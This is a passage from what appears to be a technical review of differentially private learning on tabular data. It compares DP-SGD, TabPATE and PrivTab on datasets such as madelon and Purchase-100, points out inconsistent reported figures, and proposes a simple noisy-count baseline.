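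The DP-SGD figures are hard to trust because two unrelated methods, one of which generates synthetic data, have exactly the same averages and standard deviations at both budgets. The synthetic data method's results on the five individual tables roughly match these averages, so the DP-SGD row may be a copying error. The TabPATE results are also inconsistent. At ε = 10, the accuracies on the five tables average about 64% for each of the two versions listed, not the reported 71.2%.

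A further experiment at ε = 10 included madelon, which has about 500 columns. The non-private model reached 91% on it, while TabPATE reached 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing. On Adult, which has 14 columns, TabPATE lost less than one point.

The artificial records are a likely cause. TabPATE can generate them by drawing each column's value at random from its allowed range, but a customer generated this way would buy about 300 of the 600 products in Purchase-100. TabPATE can also use some of the privacy budget to estimate each column's mean and variance, which raised balanced accuracy from 62% to 88% on one imbalanced table. On Purchase-100, these estimates would correct the number of purchases but would not capture which products are bought together.

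But poor artificial records can't be the whole explanation, because Wahdany and colleagues also tested a version in which the teachers label real held-out records, and it reached only 54% on madelon. More likely, each teacher trains on too few records to find the useful columns. A 100-class table would make this worse, since 100 teachers sharing 20,000 purchase records would each have about two per class.

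### How wide the tests were

The table shows the widest classification task for each method and the quality of the DP-SGD baseline.

| Source | Most columns | Most classes | DP-SGD baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangold and colleagues | 88,119 | 2 | Batches of one record |
| Khanna and colleagues | 500, after compression | 2 | Weak even with practically no privacy |
| Nori and colleagues | 46 | 2 | None |
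| Alrawajfeh and colleagues | 120 or fewer | 10 or fewer | Tuned, with private Adam |
| Wahdany and colleagues | About 500 | 2 | Figures unreliable |

Among the tested datasets, only dorothea has thousands of sparse columns, and none has close to 100 classes. The only careful comparison with private gradient training is for PrivTab. It uses tables of modest width, and PrivTab's lead disappears as the privacy budget grows. These results therefore don't show that a different private method would avoid the accuracy losses on Purchase-100 or Texas-100, but they don't rule it out.

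A very simple classifier would make a useful reference point. It counts how many records in each class have each feature, adds noise to all the counts once, and predicts the class whose counts best match a new record. If each record has at most 100 active features, it changes at most 100 feature counts by one each, so at ε = 4 each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 11. In a linear DP-SGD model at the same budget, it would likewise take at least about 11 records for the signal on one weight to match the noise. The counting method reaches that limit in a single step, without a learning rate or clipped gradients. If it did better than DP-SGD on Purchase-100, that part of DP-SGD's accuracy loss couldn't be due to the privacy requirement.
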